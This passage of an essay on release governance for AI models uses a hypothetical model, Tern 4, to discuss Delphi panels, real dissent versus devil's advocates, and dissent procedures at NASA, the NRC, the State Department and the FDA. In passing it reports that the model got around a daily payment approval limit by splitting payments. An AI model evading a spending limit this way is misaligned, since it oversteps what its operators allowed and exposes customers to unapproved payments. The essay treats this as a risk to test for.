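Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. (The summary of the 2001 chapter gives one tie, but its text lists two.) In one further study, Delphi did better on general-knowledge questions but ordinary meetings did better on forecasts, which counts against using Delphi for forecasts.

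If Delphi made no difference and each study were a coin toss, Delphi would beat plain averages in at least 12 of 14 studies only 0.6% of the time, and meetings in at least five of six studies 11% of the time. So the first result is unlikely to be luck, but the second could be. These figures assume that the studies are independent and that researchers published failures as readily as successes.

The 12 studies that favored Delphi vary in strength. Five reported a significant improvement between rounds, though two of those may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin too small to be statistically significant. In the remaining two, it helped only in some conditions. In one of these, accuracy rose when the panel knew the subject and fell when it didn't.

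Small studies also count as much as large ones. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes an experiment by the psychologist Janet Sniezek in which four groups of five students forecast sales at a campus shop. This experiment appears to count as a win on both lists.

Rowe and Wright acknowledge a bigger problem, which is that most of the experiments tested a weak version of Delphi. The participants were students who answered questions such as the diameter of Jupiter and received only an average as feedback, without reasons. A proper Delphi with experts might do better than these experiments suggest. But the ordinary meetings were artificial too, since their members had little stake in the answer and didn't know whose judgment to trust, so real colleagues might also do better than those students did.

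The most useful result for a release panel comes from an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996. Between rounds, some participants saw the group's average, some saw the others' reasons without the average, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their estimates least but improved most in accuracy, because their changes tended to be towards the truth. The more accurate participants also tended to keep their estimates while the less accurate ones changed theirs, which moved the group closer to the truth.

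For Tern 4, this suggests giving the panel the reasons before any average. Even the list of estimates puts some pressure on the member who estimated 35%, because it shows that ten people estimated below 6%. The facilitator could reduce that pressure by handing out the reasons first and the numbers ten minutes later.

It is less clear whether members should talk between rounds. Rowe and Wright found two studies in which nominal groups, whose members talk, were more accurate than Delphi groups, three with no notable difference, and one in which Delphi did better. Hemming and colleagues cite later work in which adding one discussion to a Delphi process improved accuracy, but that work comes from the team behind IDEA. Talking has one practical advantage for a release, since a member can reply at once with the engineer's question about whether the payments went through or the log only recorded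 an attempt. In writing, that exchange might take a day.

### Running the meeting

The meeting takes about 90 minutes. The times below are a guess at what 12 people need.

1. **Everyone reads in silence for 20 minutes.** They read all the reasons and then all the estimates. This prevents the first speaker from choosing the subject, and it means that nobody has to pretend to have read the papers.
2. **The outlying reasons come first, for 40 minutes.** The facilitator starts with the reasons behind 35% and 20%, and then asks what makes three people so sure that the risk is only 1%. Otherwise the group could spend most of its time on what everybody already knows and reach the split payments when people are leaving. A good question from the IDEA guide is what could happen to make the estimates too high or too low.
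3. **Junior staff speak before senior staff, for 15 minutes.** This covers everything else on the list. It prevents a new evaluator from having to contradict the head of research, who may be the person who decides on her promotion.
4. **The decision-maker speaks last, for five minutes.** Until then, the decision-maker can ask factual questions but can't hint at an answer. This prevents the panel from guessing what the boss wants and moving towards it, as groups did in the experiments where everyone could see one central person's estimate.
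5. **Everyone fills in a second estimate and verdict in private, for ten minutes.** This prevents the mood of the meeting from becoming the result. Someone who went quiet under pressure can still write 20%, and someone who argued loudly for 1% can move to 10% without losing face.

The evidence for these rules is uneven. The experiments on Delphi and IDEA directly support a second private estimate. The speaking order is based on what is known about cascades and rank, and apparently nobody has tested it on a release panel. It can also put pressure on the least confident person, so the facilitator can let people pass or read from their form.

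Step 4 is harder if the chief executive, who makes the decision, stays for the whole meeting. The panel's second estimates will reflect whatever the chief executive said last, even if it was only that the evidence seemed "pretty reassuring". The panel could instead write its second estimates before the chief executive speaks. It then can't respond to the chief executive's reasons, but the chief executive has to give those in writing later anyway.

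A second difficulty is that the engineer can't defend her confidential objection without revealing that she wrote it, but if she stays silent, the meeting may misunderstand it. The facilitator can read the objection aloud and ask everyone who worked on payments to explain how the approval limit works, so the engineer can give the facts as part of her job. If only the author could answer a question, the facilitator can reply the next day instead of in the meeting. Some panels may be so afraid of the chief executive that it is better for him or her to skip the meeting and read the facilitator's notes.

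Nobody should count the second estimates as a vote. Rowe and Wright advise against holding more Delphi rounds in the hope of forcing agreement, and their advice also applies if the panel is still split after the meeting. In one study they cite, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. People also drop out as the rounds go on.

IDEA excludes anyone who doesn't complete the second round, which can badly distort the result. If the two worried members of Tern 4's panel were too busy or discouraged to fill in a second form, the mean would fall from 6.6% to 2.4% though nobody had changed their mind. A release panel should keep the first answer of anyone who doesn't give a second, and say so in the summary.

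After the meeting, the facilitator sends the decision-maker both sets of estimates, the reasons that held up in discussion, and a note on why members changed their estimates. A note such as "Five members raised their estimates after learning that nobody can switch off payments at weekends" is more useful than "The panel converged on 3%", which could describe either a good discussion or an intimidating one.

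### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Some companies would rather appoint a devil's advocate than look for someone who disagrees. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had an official argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church dropped the role in 1983. It later invited a real opponent, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, to argue against Mother Teresa, but decided that his argument was irrelevant.

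There is reasonable evidence that an appointed critic is better than none. In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that he found people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that made strategic decisions by consensus, with a devil's advocate, or through dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative plan. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) report in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* that studies of this kind generally found groups using a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry made better decisions than groups seeking consensus. They attribute this to conflict making better use of members' individual abilities.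 The groups that argued produced significantly better recommendations than their members had produced individually, on average.

Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise conclude from more than 20 years of research that both techniques improve on taking an expert's advice without challenging it.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is much more sceptical. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured a low sum. In some groups, one member appeared to argue for a high sum out of conviction. In others, one member made the same arguments, but everyone knew that the experimenter had asked for them.

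Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favour of their original position.

In the second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers looked for a version of the technique that worked. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. All four used the same script. Participants then suggested solutions to a management problem. Only those who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones.

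Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone playing a part because there is no point trying to persuade them. This is plausible, but her "sincere" dissenters were also following a script. The experiments therefore show what happens when people *believe* a dissenter is sincere, which is probably what matters for a meeting.

Other experiments, some with more realistic participants, also favour real disagreement. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and a member who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than an appointed devil's advocate did. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four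 job candidates. Groups whose members all first preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one, and groups that started with some disagreement did better.

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because the studies made different comparisons. Schwenk and Schweiger compared a devil's advocate with agreement or no criticism, while Nemeth compared one with a real dissenter. An appointed critic can be better than none and still be a poor substitute for a real dissenter.

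Some of the conflict is real, though. If a devil's advocate only makes people defend their first opinion, it is hard to see why it would improve their judgment. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, while the business studies assessed the quality of recommendations. Someone might spend most of their time defending a plan and still fix a weakness the critic pointed out. A devil's advocate probably helps a group that has no other source of criticism, but how much is uncertain.

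Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that had to decide repeatedly how to divide money between two options. Groups often keep putting money into a losing option, but they did this less when their members disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. A company that has spent a year on a model is in a similar position, and a devil's advocate may make it easier for a real minority to keep arguing.

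For Tern 4, the panel already has two real dissenters, so the facilitator doesn't need to appoint one. Asking the engineer to "play devil's advocate" on payments would be a mistake, even if meant kindly. She would be in the position of Nemeth's third advocate, who believed what she said but lost influence because someone had asked her to say it. For the same reason, staff who protect themselves with "just to play devil's advocate" may be easier to ignore. When the facilitator reads out a confidential objection, it is worth adding that its author means it. Nemeth's participants couldn't see one another either, so a dissenter may not need to be seen to be taken seriously, although those participants could tell that the same person kept arguing.

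If all 12 members had favoured the launch, a devil's advocate would make more sense. But the facilitator should first check whether the 12 had seen different evidence, and ask the wider staff again what the summary leaves out. The premortem answers will also contain some criticism. If there is still no real objection, someone who didn't build the model can argue against the launch to the panel before the second estimate.

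## What the decision-maker owes a dissenter

After the meeting on Tern 4, the engineer and the incident responder may still oppose the launch while the chief executive still wants to go ahead. The table lists six duties the company could impose on the chief executive for handling such objections, from weakest to strongest.

| Duty | What it means for Tern 4 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record the objection | The facilitator files it with the decision | Nobody has to read it |
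| Answer it in writing | The chief executive gives reasons before the launch | The answer can be empty |
| Pass it to the board | Directors see the objection and the answer before the launch | Directors may lack the time or knowledge to judge it |
| Get higher approval | The board must agree before the launch goes ahead | The board may simply defer to the chief executive |
| Delay | The launch waits while someone checks the objection | People can object just to cause a delay |
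| Give a veto | One named person can block the launch | It changes who gets that job |

NASA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the State Department each impose some of these duties, but none lets an ordinary employee block a decision by dissenting.

### Recording and answering

Recording an objection takes almost no effort, and it lets the company find out later who was right. But a company could meet a duty to record objections by filing them where nobody looks, and employees who suspect this have little reason to write them.

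A written answer is useful because the chief executive has to give reasons that other people can check. If three of Tern 4's 12 panel members object and each answer takes half an hour, the chief executive spends 90 minutes on them. A bigger problem than the time is an answer such as "We have carefully considered your concerns", which would fit any objection. The NRC (2020) sets a good test by requiring its written evaluation of an employee's objection to include enough detail for an independent reader to understand the basis for the decision.

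The State Department's Dissent Channel has relied mainly on these two duties for more than 50 years. It grew out of arguments over the Vietnam War. In February 1971 the department told its officers they were free to dissent. Two months later, staff at the consulate in Dhaka sent a telegram urging the Nixon administration to act against the Pakistani army's violence in what is now Bangladesh. Berndt and Holzer report in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that the telegram didn't change American policy. When the department issued its first instructions for dissenting that November, the chair of an internal staff forum objected that nobody had to act on the messages. The department formally created the channel in April 1972 and put its Policy Planning Staff in charge.

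The Policy Planning Staff generally passes each message to the secretary of state and a few other senior officials. The staff has two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Employees sent almost nine messages a year on average between 1972 and 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977.

The effect of these messages is hard to judge because the department doesn't publish them. Berndt and Holzer say the messages often feed into policy discussions and have sometimes changed how leaders thought about a problem years later. Berndt is a historian at the department and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they know it well but aren't neutral. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's comparison of dissent channels at several agencies, found few public success stories. The Foreign Service Journal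 (2011) argues that the Nixon administration oversold the channel as a way for rank-and-file diplomats to influence policy.

How a diplomat presents an objection may matter as much as the channel it goes through. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, a veteran official admits that he doesn't read embassy cables when he is busy, but says a memo makes a difference if it requires a policymaker to tick "yes" or "no". The facilitator for Tern 4 could likewise turn each objection into a yes-or-no question, such as "Should the approval limit cover daily totals before we launch?", so that the chief executive has to make a decision instead of promising to consider the objection.

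### Passing an objection upward: the Challenger launch

Sending objections to the board means the chief executive is no longer the only person who knows about them. But directors may not understand the technical details, and they will stop reading if they receive every minor complaint. The company could send them only objections that concern severe harm or that the chief executive has rejected. Directors need to see these objections before the launch, whereas Anthropic's board normally receives staff feedback after the decision.

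The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when an objection stops one level below the person making the decision. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had worried about these seals for some time. In July 1985 one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned Thiokol's vice-president for engineering in a memo that a failure could cost lives. On the evening before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol held a conference call with NASA and sent charts recommending against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous launch. The engineers expected the seals to be at about 29°F (−2°C).

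The NASA managers responsible for the boosters reacted badly. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again. The senior manager in the room then told the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend a launch and did not poll the engineers. NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing, and Thiokol faxed a signed page. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later said he had refused to sign it.

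By midnight on the night before the Challenger launch, NASA had a signed document in favour of launching but no written record that the engineers still disagreed. Nobody told Jesse Moore, who made the final launch decision, about the argument. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

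Written dissent could therefore have made a difference if someone had been required to send it to Moore. The commission was judging with hindsight, and officials who approve a disastrous launch have good reason to say they would have listened. But the engineers had already put their fears in writing, and managers with a schedule to keep decided how far up the organization to pass them.

A written case prepared with more time might also have been stronger. During the call, NASA's managers could point out that a seal had been damaged on a flight at 75°F, which made temperature seem less important. This comparison ignored the flights without damage. The commission looked at all 24 earlier flights for which it had data and found heat damage on all four with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged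 flights would include the four coldest would have been 35 in 10,626, or 0.3%. (The true case is a little weaker, because the commission could choose the dividing line after seeing the results.)

### Approval from a higher level

NASA now has a procedure for taking such disagreements up the hierarchy. It covers what NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) calls a "formal dissent", a substantive disagreement important enough for higher management to review promptly. The procedure works roughly like this:

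1. The employee gives a sound reason for the objection and asks NASA to record and resolve it. "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" isn't enough, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older presentation.
2. Both sides present their views together to the next level of management. They also inform managers at least two levels above the original decision.
3. If the dissenter is unhappy with the outcome or how NASA reached it, they can appeal level by level, as far as the head of the agency.

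Technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety and health, guide the process. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, their funding doesn't come from the projects they oversee, so a project manager can't cut their budget for siding with a dissenter.

The joint presentation is a particularly good idea because the two sides have to agree on what they disagree about, which saves the next manager from working it out. But the procedure doesn't guarantee good decisions. In February 2026 NASA published a report on the test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which left two astronauts stuck on the International Space Station for months. Scientific American reports that NASA's own decision-making and leadership were partly to blame.

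Only the board is above an AI company's chief executive. If a dissenter claims that a safeguard against severe harm doesn't work and the chief executive wants to launch anyway, the company could require the board's approval. Boards meet rarely, so a committee of two or three directors would have to be available at short notice. They would also need advice from an expert who didn't build the safeguard.

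Even when an objection reaches the head of an organization, that person may not want to judge it. This happened at the FDA in 2016 with eteplirsen, a drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In this fatal disease, muscles waste away because they lack a protein called dystrophin. The manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, relied mainly on a trial of 12 boys. It sought accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant if a laboratory measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit for patients. In April an FDA advisory committee voted 7 to 6 that the evidence fell short.

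The FDA then asked for more data. In 12 boys treated for 48 weeks, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level. The agency's reviewers thought this was too little to help. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, disagreed and decided in July to approve the drug.

Ellis Unger, who led the office that had reviewed eteplirsen, appealed Woodcock's decision in writing four days later. He called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo" and warned that approval would give families false hope. Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, chaired a board that examined the dispute and shared Unger's doubts about the evidence. But the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgment, and the FDA approved the drug on 19 September.

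Unger's dissent, unlike that of the Thiokol engineers, reached the head of the agency in full, but it didn't change the decision. The FDA published the appeal and the ruling, so doctors and insurers could read the case against the drug from people who had studied the data. The insurer Anthem declined to cover eteplirsen the following month, though it might have done so anyway because the evidence for the drug was weak.

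The dissent might have achieved more if Califf had been obliged to judge the evidence afresh instead of deferring to Woodcock, though he might still have agreed with her. An AI company should decide in advance which question its board has to answer. Directors can easily confirm that the chief executive considered the objection, but the dissenter's question was whether the biology filter is good enough, which would take them more work to answer.

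### Delaying the decision

A delay gives someone time to check an objection before it is too late. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, builds such a delay into its "non-concurrence process", which lets staff object to a document while colleagues are still drafting it.

1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally. If that fails, they fill in a form with their reasons, the possible consequences and an alternative.
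2. The employee's supervisor adds comments. A neutral coordinator then summarises the disagreement, and the employee corrects the summary.
3. If the employee has asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator writes one and explains any decision to change nothing.
4. Everyone who has to approve the document receives the form. People who have already approved it can withdraw their approval.
5. A manager, normally one above the person who will sign the document, approves the response to the objection. Except in rare cases, nobody can sign the document before this.

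The fourth step would be useful for a release panel because it helps people who gave approval before they knew about a problem. If the document goes to the NRC's commissioners, the form must go with it. For example, in a paper on reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered such an objection.

A second procedure, for "differing professional opinions", covers objections to positions the agency has already adopted. A panel examines the objection. It normally has three members, usually including someone the dissenter suggested. The panel shouldn't consider the dissenter's qualifications or motives, and its advice doesn't bind the official who decides. A dissenter who wants confidentiality can submit the objection through a manager, who then acts much like a facilitator.

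This procedure has been slow. Under the rules of the NRC (2023), the agency aimed to reach a decision in 135 business days, or 27 weeks, with 10 days for screening, 10 for an attempt at a quick settlement, 10 for forming the panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision. The dissenter then had 15 business days to appeal, and the agency aimed to rule on the appeal within another 77. A dispute that went to appeal could take about 45 weeks even if everyone met their deadlines.

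In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for reviewing staff objections to 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences, one type of objection, used to take 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15. Two trial cases averaged 7.5. The agency now ranks objections by safety importance and frees staff from other work while they review one. Two cases are too few to show whether faster reviews are as thorough, and the NRC was under political pressure to speed up. But much of the old delay apparently came from reviewers fitting the work around their normal jobs, which an AI company can easily avoid.

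Staff use the NRC's two procedures about ten times a year in total, out of thousands of decisions. A release panel would produce objections more often, because it asks everyone for a view. If every objection delayed the launch, someone who opposed all new models could delay each one, and so could someone whose project needed the same computers.

Honest objections would also delay safe releases. Suppose each of 12 panel members has a 10% chance of objecting to a safe release. If their judgments are independent, at least one will object 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). Requiring two objections for a delay would lower the figure to 34%, but the company would then ignore a fault that only one person had seen.

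The delay should depend on what the objection contains. Tern 4's launch could wait for up to five working days if someone makes a factual claim that is missing from the evidence file, would matter if true, and can be checked in that time. The claim about split payments would qualify, but "I don't trust this model" would not. The company would still have to answer the latter in writing. If the company checks all the qualifying claims at the same time, ten objections cause only one delay. Someone outside the launch team should decide which objections qualify.

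The dissenter's motive matters much less than whether the fault is real, because a person who wants to slow the company down can still be right about it. If a five-day delay would cost $3 million and a serious incident would cost $100 million, the delay is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 3% chance of preventing one.

### The case against a veto

A determined chief executive could fulfil all the other duties and still launch despite the dissent. A veto for the head of safety, for example, would prevent that. The head of safety would also not have to win an argument against someone who has more power and a deadline to meet.

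The main argument against a veto is that it changes who gets the job. A chief executive may be happy to appoint a cautious, independent-minded adviser but want someone more accommodating if that person can block a launch. Suppose the cautious adviser would notice 80% of serious faults and persuade the chief executive to act on half of them. That would prevent 40% of the faults from reaching customers. An accommodating veto-holder who noticed only 30% would prevent at most 30%. The cautious adviser would do better as long as the chief executive acted on more than three-eighths of the warnings.

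This argument is weaker if the chief executive doesn't choose the veto-holder. The board could appoint that person for a fixed term and agree to explain any early dismissal publicly. At OpenAI, by contrast, leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and might choose more compliant people if the group had a veto.

People who hold a veto also come under pressure. Thiokol had something close to a veto on the Challenger launch, since NASA's George Hardy had said he wouldn't overrule it. But after NASA's managers pushed back, Thiokol's own managers reversed its recommendation against launching, so NASA didn't have to overrule it. The Thiokol engineers who still objected had no veto.

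It therefore seems best to leave the power to block a launch with the board rather than give panel members a veto. For Tern 4, the company could record every objection, answer each one before the launch, and send those about severe harm to the board. It could also delay the launch briefly to check the facts it can, and require the board's approval if the chief executive wants to launch despite evidence that a safeguard against severe harm has failed.

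### How AI releases differ

The NRC and FDA staff who dissented worked for regulators and were judging other organisations' products. Staff at an AI company are judging their own employer's product. They know it better than a regulator would, but they have more to lose by criticising it. An AI company also usually doesn't need a regulator's permission to release a model, so if its board rejects an objection, there may be nobody else who can stop the launch. Both differences are reasons to give dissenters stronger rights inside the company.

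Frequent releases are a reason to use lighter procedures than the NRC's. A company that releases a new model every two months would launch three more before the agency's old 27-week process ended. Its new targets of two to four weeks are closer to what a company could accept, but a five-day check is more realistic for most objections.

An AI company might lose customers to a rival if it pauses to consider a dissent, a risk the State Department and the NRC don't face. Its managers can therefore argue that a delay would only help a less careful competitor. This could be true of a six-month delay but is much less plausible for a five-day one. Because managers could use the argument to justify any launch, they should have to name the competitor, say what it is likely to release, and explain how a short delay would make people less safe.

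How the company responds to an objection should also depend on whether it can undo the release. Nobody could recall Challenger after it launched, but the FDA can withdraw a drug. If customers use a model through the company's own servers, the company can restrict it or switch it off, though some harm may already have happened. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back. An objection to publishing weights therefore deserves a longer delay, and the release should require the board's approval even if the chief executive thinks the objection is weak.

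### A model reply

In the reply below, which the facilitator passes on, the decision-maker answers the incident responder's objection about weekend payments. The decision-maker rejects the responder's advice but accepts the fact it was based on.

> **Tern 4: reply to objection 2**
>
> 6 May. Copies to the panel and the board.
>
> You wrote that nobody can switch off payments at weekends, so a fault on Friday night could continue until Monday. You advised us to delay the launch for six weeks while we train a weekend team. You have confirmed that this summary is fair.
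>
> You are right about weekends, and the evidence file should have mentioned it. But I have decided to launch on 12 May. Payments will switch off automatically from Friday evening to Monday morning. The switch worked in all 20 trials. Since 20 trials can't rule out an occasional failure, an engineer will also check it every Friday.
>
> A fault on a weekday night could still last three hours. We will start with 100 customers and limit each to $2,000 a day, so I expect to lose at most $200,000 in a day. I accept that risk.
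>
> I will turn off payments for everyone if the switch fails once, or if we confirm a single payment without approval.
>
> If you still disagree, please tell the facilitator by 8 May. The board will receive your response before the launch.
>
> *Chief executive, Tern 4*

The responder can check each of these claims. For example, a switch that failed 14% of the time would still pass 20 trials in a row about 5% of the time, so the responder might ask for more trials. The $200,000 figure holds only if the model can't get around the new daily limit, and it got around the old one by splitting payments. The responder could fairly ask the chief executive to show that someone has tested the new limit before the launch.

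## Checking whether the procedure works

If Tern 4 launches and nothing goes wrong in the first 90 days, the company will have learned almost nothing about its panel. Even the most worried member put the chance of a serious incident at 35%, so every member thought a quiet launch was more likely than not. An incident wouldn't be conclusive either, since events with a 2.5% chance sometimes happen.

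Comparing many releases would be better, but no company makes enough of them. Suppose the procedure cut the chance of a serious incident from 5% to 2.5% per release. By a standard calculation, a company would need about 900 releases with the procedure and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one release every two months, those 1,800 releases would take 300 years.

### Scoring the forecasts

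The company can also score the estimates that panel members gave before each release. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an incident counting as 1 and no incident as 0. A forecast of 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if there is an incident. Lower scores are better, and people get the best expected score by writing the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 20% can expect an average score of 0.16 from writing 20% and 0.19 from writing 2.5%.

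Suppose one of 20 releases leads to a serious incident. Before every release, the panel puts the chance of such an incident at 2.5% and one dissenter puts it at 20%. A second, more selective dissenter puts it at 20% before five releases, including the one that goes wrong, and at 1% before the other 15.

| Forecaster | Score from 19 quiet releases | Score from the incident | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
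| Panel | 19 × 0.025² = 0.012 | 0.975² = 0.951 | 0.963 | 0.048 |
| Constant dissenter | 19 × 0.2² = 0.760 | 0.8² = 0.640 | 1.400 | 0.070 |
| Selective dissenter | 4 × 0.2² + 15 × 0.01² = 0.162 | 0.8² = 0.640 | 0.802 | 0.040 |

The panel scores better overall than the constant dissenter, even though it gave the one incident a probability of only 2.5%. The dissenter, who always forecast 20%, did better by 0.31 on the incident but worse by 0.75 across the quiet releases. The panel's better score is fair, within limits, because one incident in 20 releases is a rate of 5%, which is closer to 2.5% than to 20%.

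But someone who wrote 0% every time would score 0.050, almost as good as the panel, despite having ruled out something that happened. When incidents are this rare, careful and complacent forecasters get nearly the same score. Luck also affects the result. Even if the true chance of an incident were 20% for every release, there would be a 21% chance of two or fewer incidents in 20 releases, in which case the panel would still have the better score.

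The Brier score also doesn't account for the cost of mistakes. In the earlier example, an incident cost $100 million and a delay that removed the risk cost $5 million. A chief executive who followed the panel would never delay and would lose $100 million on the one incident. One who followed the constant dissenter would delay 20 times and also lose $100 million. If an incident cost $200 million, following the dissenter would cost half as much as following the panel, but both Brier scores would stay the same.

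Following the selective dissenter would have meant five delays, costing only $25 million. Someone who can tell risky releases from safe ones is very valuable, but a single incident is weak evidence of that skill. A person who picked five of the 20 releases at random would include the bad one a quarter of the time. The written reasons can help separate skill from luck. If the selective dissenter warned about split payments and the incident involved a stolen password, the good score was probably luck.

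### Measures that are available sooner

The company can learn more quickly from how the procedure runs. Each measure below can mislead, and people can manipulate most of them once they know somebody is watching.

| Measure | Good sign | How it can mislead or invite gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate by rank and team | Junior staff answer as often as senior staff | The one missing form may come from the only person who tested payments. Staff under pressure to respond can send in empty forms |
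| Spread of estimates before and after discussion | Estimates move when members learn new facts | They also converge when people give in. Members who expect pressure can start with extreme numbers |
| Objections that brought new facts | The decision-maker learns something that the evidence file lacked | A thorough file leaves less to find. Staff can keep a fact out of the file so that they can "discover" it later |
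| Conditions added to the release | Objections lead to changes | A decision-maker can add harmless conditions, or credit the panel with ones already planned |
| Time to reply | Dissenters hear back before the launch | The quickest reply is an empty one |
| Staff belief that dissent is safe and useful | Most people would object again | The people who had the worst experience may have left, or may not trust the survey |

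The number of new facts the panel finds is probably the best measure, because finding them is its main purpose and other people can check them. The company should count only facts that someone outside the launch team has confirmed and that could have changed the decision or its conditions. For Tern 4, the lack of weekend cover would count, since the chief executive accepted the point and changed the launch plan.

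Publishing response rates by rank and team would reveal who stayed silent, because dividing 12 people this way leaves groups of one or two. The facilitator can pool data from several releases before publishing a breakdown.

### What agencies learned from checking their own procedures

The NRC has examined its dissent procedures repeatedly. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed the non-concurrence process and the differing professional opinions programme. Harrison worked for the office that runs both, so he wasn't independent, but he was frank about how little the agency measured. He collected more than 400 concerns from interviews and documents, but the agency's tracking systems could confirm only the complaints about slowness, because they held no relevant data on the others. According to his comparison, which drew mostly on a 2013 consultants' report, NASA,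 the Federal Aviation Administration and the FDA had no performance measures apart from staff surveys.

Harrison also rejected counting objections, the most obvious measure, because the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Staff might object more because they trust the procedure more, or because managers have stopped listening to them informally. He recommended recording which objections made a positive difference and how many hours each one took.

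He named two failures that the agency had to avoid. Someone with a good objection might never raise it, or might raise it without changing the decision. The first failure leaves no record, so a company that studies only its completed forms will miss it. Among the people he heard from, dissenters mostly complained that the procedures didn't work well, while the managers who ruled on the dissents mostly complained about the effort. A company that asked only its managers would probably make the procedure faster without making dissenters trust it more.

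Surveys of dissenters can also mislead if they omit former staff. NRC (2014) reported that staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004. The agency surveyed only the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, and eight said they had been treated fairly. These results are encouraging, but the filers who had left may have had more to complain about.

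People who used the non-concurrence process gave a much more negative account. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that 75% of those who answered an internal survey said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting.

A later internal study of reprisals, released with redactions in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), also complicates the more favorable result. It includes a survey of people whose differing professional opinion cases closed between 2005 and 2013, apparently the same survey that drew nine replies. Some of them believed that the agency had reassigned them, excluded them from work or rated them lower. A dissenter can evidently feel heard and still think that speaking up hurt their career. Everyone who answered a second survey, in 2016, felt excluded from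 work and passed over for advancement, according to Utility Dive, which cites a critic who had seen the unredacted study. The agency had removed the number of respondents to protect their identities, so readers can't tell how many people this finding covers.

These are perceptions, and their causes are hard to establish. The agency's inspector general compared performance ratings and confirmed that several people had received lower scores right after they objected, but couldn't show that the objection was the reason. Formal complaints are even less reliable evidence. The reprisal study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, yet in a 2015 survey 20% of employees had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. Many of them may have heard about the same few people. Even so, an AI company that receives no complaints of retaliation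 shouldn't conclude that none occurred. It could compare dissenters' ratings and promotions with those of other panel members over several releases.

Sometimes the people involved don't know the rules. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) found that, of 43 people interviewed who had filed or handled an objection, 70 percent misunderstood their own rights, roles or responsibilities. A company could check for this in a week by asking a few panel members whether they know who will see their names.

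The audit examined whether the process was operating as intended, and Harrison examined how to improve it, but neither tested whether it improved the agency's decisions. The best evidence of this is testimony. At a workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that promotes nuclear energy, a former branch chief said that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without the differing professional opinions programme. The Alliance also reports that some disputes took years and distracted staff from more important safety work.

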